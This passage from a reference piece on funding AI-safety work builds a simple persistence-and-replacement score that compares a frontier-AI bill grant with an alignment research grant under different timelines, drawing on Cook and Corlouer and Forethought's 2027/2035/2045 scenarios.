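Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how poorly it handles other people's research, which a funder comparing two grants can't ignore. They suggest raising the discount rate to represent the chance that someone else solves the problem first. The model also uses a single decay rate for all influence, whether it comes from a statute or a friendly contact at an AI company, although a statute may last decades longer.

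### A score with three clocks

A simpler score can treat each kind of work separately and include replacement. It was devised for this reference and doesn't come from a published model.

Suppose a law passes today and is valuable only if it is in force when the critical period begins. Three things could happen, each with its own rate per year:

- The critical period begins, at rate *h*.
- Legislators repeal the law, at rate *δ*.
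- A similar law would have passed without the team, at rate *ρ*.

The team makes a difference only if the critical period comes before both repeal and the similar law. If repeal comes first, the law is no longer in force when it is needed. If the similar law would have come first, the world would have had its protection anyway.

The chance that none of the three has happened by time *t* is *e*^(−(*h* + *δ* + *ρ*)*t*), and the chance that the critical period begins in the next short interval d*t* is *h* d*t*. Adding up the product of the two over all future times gives the share of the law's value that counts:

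share for a law = *h* ÷ (*h* + *δ* + *ρ*)

The same reasoning works for research. If others would find the result at rate *μ* and it decays at rate *λ*, then

share for research = *h* ÷ (*h* + *μ* + *λ*)

The expected share is the same whether a method loses a little value each year or loses all of it at once on an unknown date.

A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance each year and an average wait of ten years. The table applies the formulas to four kinds of work. The rates are illustrative but loosely based on evidence from referendums, the repeal of Executive Order 14110 and the retirement of AI models. The method's 3 percent decay rate comes from Cook and Corlouer.

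| Work | Repeal or decay | Replacement | Share if *h* = 0.05 | Share if *h* = 0.1 | Share if *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| General method | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Executive order | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Finding about one model | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

An *h* of 0.05 is close to Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. An *h* of 0.3 puts the median start of the critical period a little over two years away.

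Governance and alignment work alternate down the table. A statute has a larger share than a general method, which has a larger share than an executive order. The differences shrink if the critical period is likely to begin soon, because how long work would have lasted after that matters less. At an *h* of 0.05, the statute's share is more than twelve times that of the finding about one model, but at 0.3 it is about four times as large.

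The method's share of 0.43 depends heavily on the guess that others would take ten years on average to find it. If automated researchers cut that time to two years, *μ* rises to 0.5 and the share falls to 0.16. Raising the decay rate from 3 percent to 16 percent, the fast end of the corrected range, lowers the share only to 0.28. The statute's share is just as sensitive to replacement, falling from 0.67 to 0.23 if a similar bill would have passed after three years on average.

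### The two grants

The share is only one part of a grant's value. The full score is

expected benefit = chance that the grant produces the result × benefit of having the result in time × share

Suppose the two grants cost the same. The bill grant raises the chance of passing a frontier-AI law by three percentage points, and having the law in force when the critical period begins would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The research grant has a 10 percent chance of producing a working method, which would lower the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. With *h* at 0.1:

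- bill grant: 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.67 = 0.00020, or 200 in a million
- research grant: 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.43 = 0.00022, or 217 in a million

The two grants score nearly the same only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If the team raises the chance of passage by one percentage point instead of three, the bill grant is worth 67 in a million. If it raises the chance by only 0.05 points, the average Kang found for corporate lobbying on energy bills, the grant is worth about 3 in a million. The 10 percent assumed for the research grant could be just as far off. The shares for the statute and the method differ by a factor of only about 1.5, so the chance of success will often matter more to the comparison than persistence or replacement.

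### What a delay costs

A funder that can't afford both grants this year might pay for one now and the other later. It then needs to know how much value each grant would lose if delayed.

If the research starts a year late, it keeps its value only if the critical period doesn't begin and nobody else finds the method in that year. The chance of this is

*e*^(−(*h* + *μ*)) = *e*^(−0.2) = 0.82

The decay rate isn't in the formula, because a result can't decay before it exists. The research grant therefore loses 18 percent of its value.

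The bill team has to wait for another policy window. Suppose windows open at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. The delayed work still has value if a window opens before the critical period begins and before a similar law passes anyway. The chance of this is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + *h* + *ρ*) = 0.2 ÷ 0.34 = 0.59

Missing the current window therefore costs the bill grant 41 percent of its value.

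The research grant has the higher total, but the funder should still fund the bill first. If it funds the bill now and the research next year, the expected benefit is 200 + 0.82 × 217, or about 378 in a million. If it funds the research now and the bill at the next window, the expected benefit is 217 + 0.59 × 200, or about 335 in a million.

If funding one grant means never funding the other, the funder should choose the one with the higher total value. If it will eventually fund both, it should start with the one that would lose more value by waiting, which is the bill grant here. A funder who ranks grants only by total value will therefore sometimes fund them in the wrong order. A funder who considers only urgency may spend everything on urgent work, even when that work is worth very little.

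If policy windows opened more often than about once every 21 months, the bill grant would lose less by waiting than the research grant, so the funder should pay for the research first. Both grants lose more by waiting if the critical period is nearer. With *h* at 0.3, the postponed research keeps 67 percent of its value and the postponed bill keeps 37 percent.

A grant's duration is also a delay. The research grant pays for two years of work, and the critical period or a rival may arrive before the work is finished. The chance that neither arrives first is *e*^(−0.4), or 0.67, which reduces the grant's value from 217 to 146 in a million. If the bill would pass at the end of a one-year session, the same adjustment reduces the bill grant's value from 200 to 174. The bill grant is now worth slightly more, mostly because a vote can produce its result sooner than research can.

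### Where the simple score goes wrong

The score treats every rate as constant, but Freitas-Groff's referendum data show a gap that narrows quickly and then stays open. A curve that falls from 100 points to 70 after five years and 44 after twenty, then levels off at 40, would fit his results better. With *h* at 0.1, this curve gives the statute a share of 0.65, close to the 0.67 in the table. With *h* at 0.02, it gives 0.48, compared with 0.29 from the constant rates. The simple formula is therefore good enough for a statute if the critical period is likely to come within a couple of decades, but it undervalues the statute if the wait is much longer.

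Assuming a constant *h* can cause a larger error for short-lived work than for lasting work. With *h* at 0.1, the critical period has about a 10 percent chance of beginning within a year, and an executive order gets most of its score from the chance of such an early start. If the critical period were certain to begin in exactly ten years, the average wait would be the same, but the order's share would fall from 0.14 to about 0.002. The statute's share would fall only from 0.67 to 0.61.

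The formulas also treat the events as independent. But a law can pass only when a policy window is open, so the rate of windows and the rate of replacement are connected. AI systems that do research could raise *μ* and *h* together.

The value of each grant may also depend on the other. The score adds their benefits, but in Cook and Corlouer's preparedness formula, research and influence are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. For example, a law that requires a test for hidden behaviour would be worth more if a working test existed.

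The score also leaves out the partial credit a team keeps when the later law would have been weaker. If that law would have been 60 percent as effective, the statute's share rises from 0.67 to about 0.76.

Finally, the example leaves out harmful outcomes, which the funder has to score separately and subtract.

### If AI research becomes automatic in 2027, 2035 or 2045

People disagree about *h* more than about most of the other rates, but *h* makes little difference to the choice between these two grants. The table gives each grant's value in chances per million, after allowing for the time the work takes.

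| *h* | Bill grant | Research grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 137 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 146 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 157 |

Tripling *h* from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the bill grant's value by only 5 percent and the research grant's by 8 percent. If the critical period comes sooner, finished work is more likely to still be in use when it begins, but the work is also less likely to be finished in time.

These figures assume that, whenever the critical period begins, preventing a catastrophe is worth the same and a grant can reduce the risk by the same amount. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions both assumptions. It compares how much good people can do if AI systems take over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

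For work against an AI takeover, Forethought multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Two of its researchers estimated that value by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a society that fails to reflect well or to reconcile different values. One got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first researcher's estimates are three to five times as high as the second's, but both researchers value preventing a takeover most in 2035. The first values it 29 percent more in that year than in 2027, and the second 54 percent more.

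2027 scores lower mainly because a few people could more easily seize power in a sudden transition. In 2045, the main problem is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are more likely to have a large influence. Forethought has little confidence in these numbers and says the same researchers could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day.

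The dates also allow a test of the score without a constant *h*. If a piece of work is finished at the end of 2026 and the critical period begins *T* years later, the share that counts is exp(−*T* × *s*), where *s* is the sum of the other two rates.

| Work finished at the end of 2026 | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| General method | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
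| Executive order | 0.55 | 0.005 | Below 0.001 |
| Finding about one model | 0.30 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Forethought's values change how the dates compare. If success in 2027 counts as 1, the statute is worth 0.95 in the 2027 scenario and between 0.82 and 0.98 in the 2035 scenario. The higher stakes in 2035 roughly make up for the chance that legislators repeal the law or would have passed a similar one anyway. Despite those higher stakes, the method falls from 0.88 to between 0.40 and 0.48. The executive order and the finding about one model have almost no value after 2027, whatever the stakes.

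The research grant wouldn't help in the 2027 scenario, because its two years of work wouldn't be finished. It would help only if the critical period started later, but before others would have found the method anyway.

Forethought's other factor is how much a person or funder can reduce the risk in each scenario. Like Cotton-Barratt, it expects each person's work to achieve more if the critical period comes early. It estimates that preparing for 2027 is better than preparing for 2035 only if the work would reduce takeover risk by about 30 to 50 percent more in the 2027 scenario. For example, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prepare for 2027 only if they could lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario.

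Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. It is less convinced that funders do, because spending large sums well requires time to start organisations and train people. It suggests that funders focus more on scenarios near 2035, when they may also be able to pay for AI systems that do safety research under human control.

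This advice fits a foundation with billions of dollars better than a choice between two small grants. If the bill team already exists, paying its salaries for a session is close to direct work, and it could matter even in 2027. The value of a grant to recruit and train a new research team would depend much more on having time to use that team.

Some laws have another purpose, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Forethought classes this as improving the future if no AI takeover happens, and tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios more than ten years away, when it expects a takeover to be less likely. Of the items in the table, only the statute keeps much of its share for that long.

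Better forecasts could still change how much a funder spends each year. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a median AGI date of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder that went from being almost certain of the later date to almost certain of the earlier one could raise its chance of success by 35 to 40 percent by changing its spending. For a funder that switched the other way, the gain was about 20 percent. These gains are relative, and they rely on the same guesses as the original model.

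But if the funder's confidence in either date changed by less than ten percentage points, changing the schedule helped little or not at all. Cook found that even a change from 40 to 60 percent made very little difference. So a funder who already assigns both dates a substantial probability would probably learn more by checking whether three percentage points is a reasonable estimate for the bill grant.
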